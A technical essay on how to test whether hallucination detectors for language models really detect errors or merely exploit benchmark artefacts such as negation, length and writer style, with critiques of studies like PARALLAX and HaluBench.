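TruthfulQA shows why first words matter. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, reported that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the question. The benchmark's makers responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier still had an AUROC of 0.715 on the new version, which fell to 0.592 without the two negation features. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

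The benchmark's subject partly explains this cue. A benchmark about misconceptions needs many questions whose true answer is negative, such as "nothing" when the question asks what happens if you break a mirror. But a detector that learned to rate answers opening with "No" as true would not be much use elsewhere.

A low score for one baseline doesn't mean the next will also score low. On SNLI, the six features gave an AUROC of only 0.591, but the 2018 bag-of-words classifier did far better than chance on the same dataset because the cue was in which words appeared.

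The classifier for the last step can be a small fine-tuned language model or a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, but it should store few facts. A large model can judge a full-sentence answer such as "The Earth is flat" without seeing the question, so it isn't blind to the truth. Namjoo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a language model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on the answer options alone, reached 83% on the newer TruthfulQA, though some of that score may come from the model's knowledge. This problem is smaller in faithfulness tasks, where the label depends on a source that the classifier doesn't see.

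One can also use the detector itself as a baseline by removing the question or source from its prompt, as Quevedo and colleagues did with HaluEval's summaries.

### Keeping related answers together

The three trained baselines need separate training and test data, because a bag-of-words classifier can always fit its training examples with some combination of words. The choice of split also affects the score.

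Suppose the benchmark contains the false answer "He belonged to the Labour Party" and the true answer "He belonged to the Conservative Party". If the false answer is in the training set and the true one is in the test set, the classifier learns to associate "belonged" and "Party" with falsehood, and then tends to label the true answer false. Splitting pairs lowers the baseline's score and can hide a real leak, so both answers to a question should go in the same set. Namjoo and colleagues kept pairs together in all their tests on paired data.

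The error goes the other way when related texts share a label, because a random split then makes the baseline's score too high. In BookMIA, another of the datasets that Das and colleagues examined, every excerpt from a book has the same label, so a classifier can label a test excerpt correctly by recognising a character's name from the training data. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 0.914 with a random split and 0.803 when no author's books appeared in both training and test data. The same could happen in a hallucination benchmark that repeats one answer with several source passages.

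The detector and the baselines should use the same split and test examples. To test whether a gap between them is larger than expected by chance, one can resample whole questions, with all their answers, from the test set and recompute both AUROCs each time. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier had high accuracy on a dataset of model-written biographies, but only because most of the examples had the same label.

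### Reading the result

If the detector scores no higher than a blind baseline, the benchmark can't distinguish a detector that recognizes errors from one that picks up the cue. The match doesn't prove that the detector uses the cue, because two scores can reach the same AUROC in different ways. If both have an AUROC of 0.90, each puts 90% of the pairs in the right order, but they may both be right on as few as 80%.

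Testing this requires data in which the cue points to the false answer. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 pairs of answers about common misconceptions. In each pair, the false answer starts with a negation, contains hedging and is longer, while the true answer is a bare statement. They then tested nine classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, each using a different model's internal representation of the text.

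The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong, as intended. Five of the nine detectors got fewer than half right, and the worst got 27%. The other four got between 59% and 63%. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to these cues, all nine got between 53% and 68% right. Some had clearly learned the cues from TruthfulQA, and others seem to have relied on them less, although all nine were trained on the same leaky data.

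If the detector scores well above every baseline, it uses information that they lack, but that information may not be about truth. Suppose the false answers repeat words from their questions, and the true ones contain just as many ordinary words that are not in the question. No baseline that uses only the answer can tell the two apart, but a language model with the question in its prompt assigns the repeated words high probability. For this reason, Namjoo and colleagues warn that a low score from their features doesn't show that a dataset is free of artefacts. Counting the words that each answer shares with its question would detect this cue.

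A blind baseline that performs poorly on average can still find a strong cue in a few examples. The image captions in LAION-MI, one of the membership datasets, were chosen so that a classifier could hardly tell the two classes apart on average. Das and colleagues still found rare characters, including some Russian letters, that appeared mainly in one class. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their blind method identified 8.9% of the training examples, while the best published method identified 2.5%. A detector that will flag only the most suspicious few percent of responses should therefore be compared with blind baselines at that threshold, as well as on AUROC.

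### PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu applied the idea to hallucination detection on a large scale in *PARALLAX* (May 2026). Their comparison covered 22 detection methods, 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, and six datasets, but they ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other models, they tested a few methods on TruthfulQA and HaluBench.

They divide the datasets into two groups. In HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, their prompts contained both the correct and the hallucinated answer. They call this "teacher-forced", a term that usually has the broader meaning of feeding a model text it didn't write. They call RAGTruth and HaluBench "live-generation" datasets, in which a model responded freely and someone labelled the response afterwards.

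Their control measures how closely the hallucinated answer's wording matches the reference answer's, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no language model. They report an AUROC of 0.98 for it on HaluEval. They mark a detector's result as an artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's on the same dataset, a threshold they chose because it is about twice the typical margin of error in their experiments.

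They also tested their own detector, DRIFT, a classifier trained on how a model's activations change from layer to layer. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the benchmark's answers, but fell to 0.62 when they had the model generate new ones. Such a drop would be expected if most of the original performance came from the way the benchmark's answers were written. But regenerating the answers also requires new labels and replaces the errors with ones that may be harder to detect, so the drop of 0.34 doesn't measure the effect of the artefact alone.

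The table compares the control and Namjoo and colleagues' six features with two methods that use only token probabilities. One is the mean log-probability, and the other is a classifier trained on log-probability statistics such as the minimum, variance and slope over the response.

| AUROC | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
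| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| Six surface features | 0.973 | 0.821 | 0.715 | – | – | 0.971 (HaluEval part only) |

The mean log-probability is useless or nearly useless on every dataset, while the classifier looks strong on HaluEval and MedHallu. Length could explain much of this difference. A correct answer in HaluEval is often a single word, and if that word is one token, the variance of its log-probabilities is exactly zero. Zero variance therefore marks an answer as short, and so probably correct, even when length isn't an input to the classifier. The minimum log-probability also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. Neither effect helps a detector that uses only the mean.

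On RAGTruth, where nobody wrote false answers on purpose, the classifier's advantage over the mean disappears, but this result doesn't rule out a weak signal. With 500 responses, of which 153 contain hallucinations, random guessing would produce AUROCs within about 0.06 of 0.5. If the result comes from only the fifth of the data that Hussain and Kantarcioglu set aside for testing, the margin is about 0.12.

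On MedHallu, the classifier's 0.87 is well above the control's 0.71, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu count it as the best artefact-free result on that dataset. But it is only 0.05 above the six-feature classifier, which uses no medical knowledge, and a gap that small means little because the two results come from different samples. A method passes their test if it beats one particular control, and a better blind baseline can remove most of the margin. The margin over surface features is also small on TruthfulQA, where the best method, the activation classifier SAPLMA, scored 0.751 and the surface features scored 0.715.

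Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the poor results of plain probability scores to argue that detectors must use a model's internal activations. Their set-up may partly explain those results. If a prompt contains both the right and the false answer, the model can copy either, so both become easy to predict. HaluEval stores the two answers separately, and Quevedo and colleagues fed their models one at a time. In *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two smaller Llama models answered HaluEval's questions themselves, and perplexity had an AUROC of about 0.65 for both. The models and labels differ from those in *PARALLAX*, but this result shows that 0.49 is not an upper limit for HaluEval's questions.

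### Inconsistencies in PARALLAX

The published formula for the control can't produce the published scores. It is

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer, and tfidf turns each text into a list of word counts weighted by rarity. This gives one number for each pair of answers, whereas AUROC needs one for each answer. If both answers in a pair get the pair's number, the two classes have exactly the same set of scores and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

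Hussain and Kantarcioglu may instead have compared each answer with the reference. The correct answer would then match itself perfectly, and the AUROC would be close to 1 on every dataset with such pairs, but it was only 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The control would also not be blind, because it would use the right answer. The conclusion about HaluEval doesn't depend on this control, because Namjoo and colleagues reached 0.973 with features computed from one answer at a time.

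The artefact marks don't follow the stated rule either. On HaluEval, DRIFT's 0.96 is within 0.02 of the control but is unmarked, and the results table lists it as the best artefact-free score. A variant of DRIFT that scored 0.95 is marked. The log-probability classifier is unmarked on HaluEval because its 0.87 is too far below the control, so under this rule a detector can go unmarked by making worse use of the same cue.

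Several numbers also disagree with one another:

- The control has an AUROC of 0.77 on HaluBench in the results table and about 0.50 in the figure that presents HaluBench as free of artefacts.
- The text says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. In the table, a detector based on the variance of activations scored 0.78 and another activation-based method, PRISM, scored 0.39.
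- DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main table, 0.91 in the table of checks and 0.64 in the table that tests transfer between datasets.

The last of these matters most for the regeneration test. If 0.64 is the right starting point, the fall to 0.62 is too small to show anything. If the 0.78 on RAGTruth is correct, it contradicts the claim that no current method works on that dataset.

On RAGTruth, Llama-3.3-70B read supplied responses, because the human labels apply only to the responses that Niu and colleagues collected from other models. It is therefore also misleading to say that the model "responds freely", and its scores are weak evidence of how well it could detect its own errors.

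The choice of tasks may help explain why the scores were so low. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, and 31% of it is hallucinated, about the rate for RAGTruth's summaries and answers. They seem to have left out the data-to-text responses, which contain hallucinations far more often and let detectors score higher by recognizing the task.

### What HaluBench contains

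The main positive result in *PARALLAX* comes from HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA both reach an AUROC of 0.91. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as freely generated answers that an automated judge labelled, but Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) describe building it quite differently in *Lynx*.

| Part of HaluBench | Examples | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
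| HaluEval | 10,000 | Human-written reference answers | ChatGPT's deliberate errors |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | The datasets' reference answers | GPT-4o's edits of reference answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models' ordinary responses | The same models' own errors (160) |

Only the 900 responses from RAGTruth, or 6% of the total, are freely generated. For the 4,000 examples in the second row, Ravi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question, its reference answer and the supporting text, and asked how to change the answer "subtly such that it would be wrong". Each label depends on whether GPT-4o edited the answer. People checked 50 examples from each of the four datasets and agreed with the labels 94% of the time. Ravi and colleagues tested the detector Lynx, the automated judge in the paper's title, on HaluBench but did not use it to label the examples.

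Editing a reference answer should give a better-matched pair than writing a new falsehood. Patronus AI, the company behind HaluBench, checked the benchmark for leaks in *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, a joint post with the data-mapping company Nomic. The post maps the answers so that those with similar meanings are close together. Answers with the same label clustered, so the answer text alone seemed to predict the label, but only in the part from HaluEval. Patronus kept that part because HaluEval was the best-known benchmark. Inspecting a map by eye can miss weaker cues, though, and an edited answer still differs from a reference answer in who wrote it. A bag-of-words classifier on just the 4,000 examples built by editing would be a better test.

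The HaluEval part makes up two thirds of the benchmark, and Namjoo and colleagues' surface features score 0.971 on it. Suppose a detector picks up that cue and can't tell right from wrong in the other third, where its scores are an even mixture of those it gives to HaluEval's true and false answers. Counting pairs as in the earlier example with two tasks, 45% of the pairs lie within the HaluEval part, 11% within the rest and 44% between the two. If the classes are balanced in both parts, then

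$$\mathrm{AUROC} \approx 0.45 \times 0.97 + 0.11 \times 0.5 + 0.44 \times 0.74 \approx 0.82$$

The 0.74 is the average of 0.97 and 0.5, because half of the scores in the other third resemble scores from the opposite class and half resemble scores from the same class. So a detector that cannot recognize errors could score about 0.82 on HaluBench, if the sample in *PARALLAX* has the same composition as the whole benchmark. DRIFT and SAPLMA scored higher. Some of the difference may reflect an ability to recognize errors, or it may come from cues in GPT-4o's edits.

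The transfer results fit this explanation. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, its highest AUROC was 0.725, with HaluEval for training and HaluBench for testing. They attribute this score to the two datasets being of the same type, although elsewhere they classify the datasets as different types. A simpler reason is that most of HaluBench's examples come from HaluEval.

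### Why shuffling the labels doesn't expose an artefact

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also ran a permutation test on their highest scores. For each one, they shuffled the test labels 30 times and averaged the detector's AUROC across the shuffles. The averages were all close to 0.5, which they take to mean that the test data don't favour either class.

If the labels are shuffled many times, the average AUROC will be near 0.5 whatever the detector measures. For example, suppose four answers have 2, 3, 11 and 12 words, and the two long ones are hallucinated. A detector that measures only length has an AUROC of 1 on these labels, but its average AUROC over all six ways to label two of the four answers as hallucinated is 0.5.

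| Answers labelled hallucinated | AUROC of length |
|---|---|
| 11 and 12 words (the real labels) | 1.00 |
| 3 and 12 words | 0.75 |
| 3 and 11 words | 0.50 |
| 2 and 12 words | 0.50 |
| 2 and 11 words | 0.25 |
| 2 and 3 words | 0.00 |

Shuffling the labels gives an average score of exactly 0.5 whether the detector had been using truth or answer length, because it breaks the connection between the labels and everything else. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute one method's perfect score on HaluEval to an artefact, yet its average with shuffled labels was still 0.500.

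A permutation test shows whether a score is too high to be luck. When Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within pairs, they got AUROCs averaging 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, far below the 0.715 that their features reached on TruthfulQA, so the cue is a stable property of the dataset and not a chance pattern. A small p-value for a hallucination detector likewise means that something in the data predicts the labels. Retraining the detector after each shuffle can also reveal some mistakes in the procedure, such as copies of the same example in the training and test sets.

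Shuffling the sources is more informative in a faithfulness task. This test keeps each response and its label but replaces its source in the prompt with one from another example. If a detector compares the response with its source, its AUROC should fall to about 0.5, because the new source supports neither the faithful responses nor the hallucinated ones. If the AUROC barely changes, the detector was getting its score from the response alone.

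## Holding the suspected cue constant and measuring again

A blind baseline shows how much a cue could contribute to a detector's score. To measure its actual contribution, we have to change the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, and test the detector again. We can compare only responses that share the cue, rewrite every response in the same style, change who writes the false examples, or build examples in which probability and truth disagree. Comparing responses that share the cue needs no new text, so it is usually the first method to try.

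### Comparing responses of the same length

Suppose a benchmark has 100 correct answers and 100 false ones, and most of the false ones are long.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 10 |
| False | 10 | 90 |

A detector that flags every long answer puts 90 × 90 = 8,100 of the 10,000 pairs in the right order and 10 × 10 = 100 in the wrong order. The other 1,800 pairs are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90. Within the short answers alone, or the long answers alone, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

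Now suppose a second detector also ranks long answers above short ones, but has an AUROC of 0.65 among answers of the same length. It ranks 8,100 + 0.65 × 1,800 = 9,270 pairs correctly, for an overall AUROC of 0.93. That is only 0.03 more than length alone, even though this detector has some real ability and the first has none. The difference is much clearer within each length group, where the second detector scores 0.65 and the first scores 0.50.

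Stratifying by length works like stratifying by task, except that we have to choose the groups ourselves:

1. Choose the length groups before looking at the detector's scores, and measure length in the scoring model's tokens.
2. Compute the AUROC of length itself inside each group. If it is well above 0.5, the groups are too wide and length can still leak the label.
3. Compute the detector's stratified AUROC.

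Matching is a stricter version of the same idea. We pair each false answer with a correct one of about the same length and discard the rest. In the example, this leaves 10 pairs of short answers and 10 pairs of long ones, so 160 of the 200 answers go to waste. For a detector near 0.5, with $n_h$ hallucinated and $n_c$ correct responses, the standard error of the AUROC is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_h + n_c + 1}{12\, n_h n_c}}$$

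This gives a standard error of 0.04 for the full benchmark and 0.09 for the matched one. The 95% margin of error grows from about ±0.08 to about ±0.18, so a matched score of 0.62 could easily be luck. Stratifying keeps all 200 answers, and the average of the two within-group scores has a standard error of about 0.07. One advantage of matching is that we can retrain a classifier on the matched dataset, where length no longer helps predict the label.

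Both methods give unusual answers more weight. The matched set keeps all 20 answers that are short and false or long and correct, but only 20 of the other 180. Its score therefore measures how well the detector works when length and truth are unrelated, which may not be true of the answers people use it on.

### What remains after controlling for length

Ansari and Agrahari (2026) applied length matching to plain perplexity in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*. Four open models answered questions from HotpotQA and SQuAD using retrieved passages. For the false answers, the team prompted a model to make one small unsupported change, such as a different name, date or number, while keeping the answer short. They used a judging model to confirm that the result was unsupported. The team then matched faithful and false answers within word-count groups, leaving 746 to 2,208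 answers per combination of model and dataset.

After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, compared with 0.81 to 0.91 for perplexity, so length doesn't explain perplexity's score on these data. But the faithful answers were ordinary model output, while the false ones came from an instruction to change something. A model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so almost any edit to its answer will replace a probable word with a less probable one, whether or not the new word is true. Matching on length doesn't remove this effect. A useful control would be a third set of answers with edits that leave them correct, such as "the UK" in place of "Britain". If perplexity rose as much for those, it would be detecting edits rather than false statements.

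Perplexity detects errors less well when nobody inserted them, which suggests that the editing matters. On 875 of RAGTruth's question-answering responses, its AUROC averaged 0.584 over the four scoring models, compared with 0.87 on the matched data. Ansari and Agrahari take the RAGTruth result as evidence that their main finding is not an artefact of the edits, but a drop of that size fits the view that it is an artefact at least as well. The comparison isn't conclusive either way, because other models wrote RAGTruth's responses.

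Perplexity could also be lower for unsupported answers than for supported ones. When the models received only the top-ranked passage, perplexity scored 0.29 for one combination of model and dataset and 0.20 for another. The passage often lacked the answer, and the models then answered from memory with text to which they assigned high probability. The 0.20 is based on only seven supported answers, but its entire confidence interval is below 0.5.

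Stratifying by one cue can also leave another in place. Agnimo and colleagues split RAGTruth's responses into five groups by length. For Llama-2-13B, the share with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Token count scored 0.75 across all of this model's responses, but close to chance within the groups. Total sequence probability scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group for Mistral-7B, but fell to about 0.5 or lower for both Llama models.

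The Mistral result seems to hold after controlling for length, but each length group still mixes summaries, answers and data-to-text responses, whose hallucination rates differ greatly. Some of the 0.64 to 0.75 could therefore come from telling the tasks apart rather than detecting hallucinations. Grouping by both task and length would show whether it does, though the groups would be smaller.

### Scores by length quartile in a study of tool calls

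*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) gives a clear example of a score that length doesn't explain. It studies tool calls, the structured commands an AI agent uses to book a flight or send an email. A call counted as hallucinated if it used the wrong tool or a value, however plausible, that the user had never given or implied. The paper's detector, the Latent Critic, is a small add-on to Qwen3-4B that modifies the model's internal states and then writes a verdict. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared it with a separate model of about the same size, trained to judge the text of the conversation and the call. Neither detector is likelihood-based.

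They divided about 300 calls into four equal groups by length.

| Length in characters | Share hallucinated | AUROC of the Latent Critic | AUROC of the separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90 to 127 | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128 to 173 | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 to 853 | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The Latent Critic's score hardly changes across the four groups and stays close to its main result of 0.966, although that result is for a slightly different task, separating invented values from everything else. The score drops to 0.865 in the longest tenth of the calls, but that tenth contains only 31 calls, and the score's standard error is 0.08.

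Length was not a serious threat to this result. Ranking the calls by length group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59, based on the shares in the table, which is far below 0.966. Checking for length would have mattered more for token entropy, the study's simplest likelihood-based method, because its score of 0.674 is much closer to 0.59. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh don't report that score by length.

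### Passing both classes through the same rewriter

Length is easy to measure and group by, but writing style isn't. If people wrote the correct answers and a chatbot wrote the false ones, no subset of the data has the same style in both classes. One solution is to have a single model rewrite all the answers.

1. Choose a rewriter other than the scoring model, and give it the same instruction for every response. For example, it could restate the answer as one sentence of 8 to 15 words, keeping every claim and adding none. It must not see the label or the reference answer.
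2. Recheck the label of every rewritten response, with people or a judge who can't see the original label.
3. If a label has changed, drop the response along with its partner, and record how often this happens in each class.
4. Repeat the blind baselines on the new text. If they still score well, the rewriting did not remove the cue.
5. Measure the detector again.

In HaluEval, the correct answer "Conservative" might become "He belonged to the Conservative Party", and a long false answer might become "He belonged to the Labour Party". The two answers then differ only in the party name, which determines whether each is correct.

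The second step is essential because a language model may correct an error while rewriting an answer. Asked to restate "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it may write "Canberra". If this happened to a fifth of the false answers and nobody updated the labels, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.74, assuming the corrections were unrelated to its scores. Dropping the corrected answers can also distort the comparison. The model is most likely to correct the errors it can identify, and many of these are probably also easy for a likelihood-based detector to catch. The remaining errors are then harder than the original set, so part of any fall in the detector's score may come from losing the easy ones. Scoring the original versions of the remaining answers measures this effect.

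If a detector's score stays about the same after the same rewriter has rewritten every answer, the score doesn't come from the writer's style. It may still come from the content, for instance if the false answers contain more details or repeat more of the question. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because rewriting turns every answer into a supplied response and makes the wording more uniform. It may also remove wording that showed the original hesitation. To check that the rewriter removes style, we can have it rewrite correct answers by both writers, then train a classifier to identify who wrote each one. Since all of these answers are true, any success comes from the remaining style.

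The nearest published test is the one in which Hussain and Kantarcioglu regenerated HaluEval's answers, but that replaced the errors along with the wording.

### Changing who wrote the false examples

A detector may have learned patterns specific to the model that wrote its false examples. To check this, we can train it on false examples from one model and test it on false examples from another.

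In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with human-written reviews of papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They had Qwen3-32B insert errors into individual sentences, such as a wrong number or a claim that the paper doesn't support. A filter discarded edits that left the meaning unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to detect the errors. For the swap, they had Mistral-Small-3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B insert and filter the errors in the test reviews, using the same instructions, and didn't retrain the detector. The detector is a text classifier and doesn't use token probabilities as its score.

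| Model that inserted the test errors | F1, whole reviews, NeurIPS | F1, whole reviews, ICLR | F1, sentences, NeurIPS | F1, sentences, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 94.2 |

The largest fall is 2 points, and the detector did slightly better with Llama's errors than with Qwen's, so it evidently doesn't depend on Qwen's quirks. Lin, Yao and colleagues go further and conclude that it captures inconsistencies in meaning rather than superficial features of the text.

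Even after the swap, the detector could pass by recognizing machine-edited sentences rather than errors. People wrote the correct reviews in all three test sets, a language model edited all the false ones, and chatbots share many habits, as the work on natural language inference found. The discarded edits could serve as a control, since a machine edited those sentences without changing their meaning. If the detector flagged them as often as the real errors, it would be responding to the editing. The detector also found all 20 errors that experts had identified in authentic reviews, which is some evidence against this explanation, though it raised many false alarms.

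A stronger design swaps the writers of both classes. The earlier calculation shows why. Here the truth effect is 0.3 standard deviations and the writer effect is 2 standard deviations, with a chatbot's answers scoring higher than people's.

| Who wrote the correct answers | Who wrote the false answers | Difference in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Chatbot | 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 | 0.95 |
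| Chatbot | People | 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 | 0.11 |
| People | People | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Replacing the chatbot with a similar one would leave the AUROC in the first row at about 0.95, however many chatbots we tried. Swapping the writers lowers the AUROC to 0.11, which reveals the cue. It also lets us estimate the effect of truth as 0.3, the average of 2.3 and −1.7. In practice, it is often enough to have the chatbot write the correct answers too, as in the last row, provided its instructions for the two classes are equally long and detailed.

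### Building items in which probability and truth disagree

In most true-or-false datasets, the true version of a statement is the more probable one, so a detector can succeed by recognizing plausible text. Adding the word "not" to a statement reverses its truth value, so the true version is no longer reliably the more probable one.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Probable ending | The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | The city of Tokyo is not in Japan. |
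| Improbable ending | The city of Tokyo is not in Poland. | The city of Tokyo is in Poland. |

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of this kind to study whether language models represent truth internally. They measured the correlation between the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement and whether the statement was true. The last column below converts each correlation into the AUROC that log-probability would have as a hallucination detector. The conversion is rough because it assumes equal numbers of true and false statements and normally distributed scores.

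| Statements | Correlation of log-probability with truth | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The same, with "not" | −0.89 | 0.00 |

The plain statements show that probability can track truth very closely when the model has learned the facts and all the statements follow one template, but the negated statements show that the probability reflects an association between words. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country.

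A likelihood-based detector that always scores higher likelihood the same way can't do well on both affirmative and negated statements unless it can recognize the negation. This is a harsh test of a detector meant for ordinary use, since a model rarely writes "Tokyo is not in Japan" by mistake. The test is more informative for a trained classifier, which might have learned something besides plausibility.

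Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset called "likely", whose labels don't depend on truth. It consists of 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text, each labelled only by whether it ends with the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell likely endings from unlikely ones, then used them to sort true statements from false ones.

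These classifiers did well on the plain Spanish translations, where the probable statement is nearly always the true one. They did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probability and truth are negatively correlated. They are a useful comparison for any detector that works on internal states. If training on "likely" gives the same results as training on true and false statements, the detector may have learned only plausibility. Classifiers trained on the real labels generalized better. Adding negated statements about cities to the plain ones in their training data also improved their results on negated translations, which suggests that a classifier relies less on probability when the training data separates probability from truth.

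The statements were simple and the models almost certainly knew the answers, so success on them doesn't mean a detector will find errors about facts the model never learned.

### What must not be held constant

Perplexity differs between the classes in many benchmarks, but matching on it guarantees that a perplexity-based detector scores about 0.5, because both classes then have the same distribution of perplexity. This would happen even if perplexity were an excellent guide to truth. The false answers with high perplexity would have no correct partners and would be dropped, leaving only those on which the detector fails. Statisticians call this over-control, and a fall to 0.5 under it is not evidence against the detector.

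Matching on perplexity does make sense for testing whether another detector adds anything to perplexity. If a classifier trained on activations still scores 0.70 among answers with the same perplexity, it uses information that perplexity lacks.

A useful rule is to fix only what a benchmark's builder could have decided before anyone knew whether the response would be true.

| Variable | Hold it constant? | Why |
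|---|---|---|
| Writer and instructions | Yes | The builder chooses them |
| Format, such as a full sentence or a bare name | Yes | The builder can ask for the same format in both classes |
| Length of text written on request | Yes | It mostly reflects what the builder asked for |
| Length of a model's ordinary responses | Report results with and without | It may depend on whether the model knows the answer |
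| Perplexity, entropy or lowest token probability | No, if the detector uses it | It is the signal under test |
| Agreement between repeated answers | No, for semantic entropy | It is the signal under test |

Controlling for some variables comes close to over-control even though they are not part of the score. For example, models make more mistakes about obscure people and also assign lower probability to their names. Comparing only equally obscure names would remove some real signal, but it would show whether the detector measures anything besides obscurity.

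Length is the hardest case. Santilli and colleagues point out that several detection methods depend on it, including some versions of semantic entropy that use total sequence probabilities, so leaving it uncontrolled is risky. But models do sometimes ramble when they are wrong, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers were longer even with labels from a judging model. Long responses also contain more errors simply because they make more claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, a response with 4 claims has a 19% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. Comparing only responses of equal length removes this difference, even though it would be present in ordinary use.

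*HalluCXR* (2026) found that length alone predicted hallucinations in models' responses to questions about chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.782. Among the longest fifth of the responses, 97% contained a hallucination, compared with 35% in the second-shortest fifth. The rate was 59% in the shortest fifth, which the paper attributes to one model with very short outputs. But the responses covered several kinds of question, and on targeted questions, where the answers were all short, the AUROC of length was 0.449. Some of the 0.782 must therefore reflect which questions call for long answers, and the rest may well reflect a real tendency for wrong answers to be longer.

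For a model's own responses, it is therefore best to report the detector's AUROC overall and within length groups, along with the AUROC of length alone. For example, a detector might score 0.75 overall and 0.60 within length groups, while length alone scores 0.72. A user can then expect an AUROC near 0.75 if response lengths vary as they did in the benchmark, but closer to 0.60 if they ask for one-sentence answers.

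## Testing on errors the model made itself

Researchers can hold a cue constant only if they know about it. Organic errors, which a model makes while answering normally, lack all the cues that come from telling a model to write a falsehood, including those nobody has noticed. A detector that relied on those cues should do much worse on organic errors.

### How a transfer test works

1. Develop the detector on the first dataset. Then freeze everything that depends on that dataset: the trained weights, the direction of the score and the threshold for flagging a response.
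2. Have the scoring model respond to ordinary prompts, preferably for the same task. Label the responses with people, or with a judging model that people have checked.
3. Run the frozen detector on these responses. Report its AUROC, its precision and recall at the old threshold, and the share of responses that are hallucinated.
4. Train a new detector of the same kind on part of the organic data and test it on the rest.

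The fourth step lets us compare the new detector with the frozen one. If the new detector does well and the frozen one does badly, the organic errors are detectable, and the frozen one learned something else from the first dataset. If both do badly, the errors may be hard to detect or the labels may be poor, and we learn little about the first dataset. Perplexity has no weights to train, so its fourth step only involves choosing a new direction and threshold.

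A threshold chosen on one task can fail on another even if the detector still ranks responses equally well. For example, a detector's scores might be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for correct responses and 1 for hallucinated ones. Its AUROC would be 0.76, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag 69% of the hallucinated responses and 31% of the correct ones. On a task with more technical wording, every score might be 1.5 higher. The AUROC would still be 0.76, but the old threshold would flag 98% of the hallucinated responses and 84% of the correct ones. Choosing a new threshold on a few hundred labelled responses solves this problem, but it can't help if the AUROC has fallen to 0.5.

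### Edited errors and sampled errors

In an early test of this kind, from 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues kept the task the same. They had Llama-2-13B summarize news stories, reply in conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. The organic errors are the hallucinations that annotators marked in its responses.

The synthetic errors began with human-written reference texts. For the summaries, people had edited the text to make it wrong. For the other two tasks, the team changed the source instead of the response, so that a correct reply no longer matched the fact or list it was based on. People therefore wrote the responses in both classes, which rules out the simplest kind of writer effect. Other cues remain possible. For example, ChatGPT drafted the altered facts for the conversations, and a classifier might recognize its wording in the prompt.

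The team trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and measured F1. This score depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. Flagging every response catches all of them, and if a share $p$ of the responses is hallucinated, the precision is $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A detector that labels every response as hallucinated has an F1 score of 0.67 when half the responses are hallucinated and 0.52 when 35% are. In the organic data, the share of hallucinated responses was 23% for summaries, 64% for conversations and 57% for restaurants.

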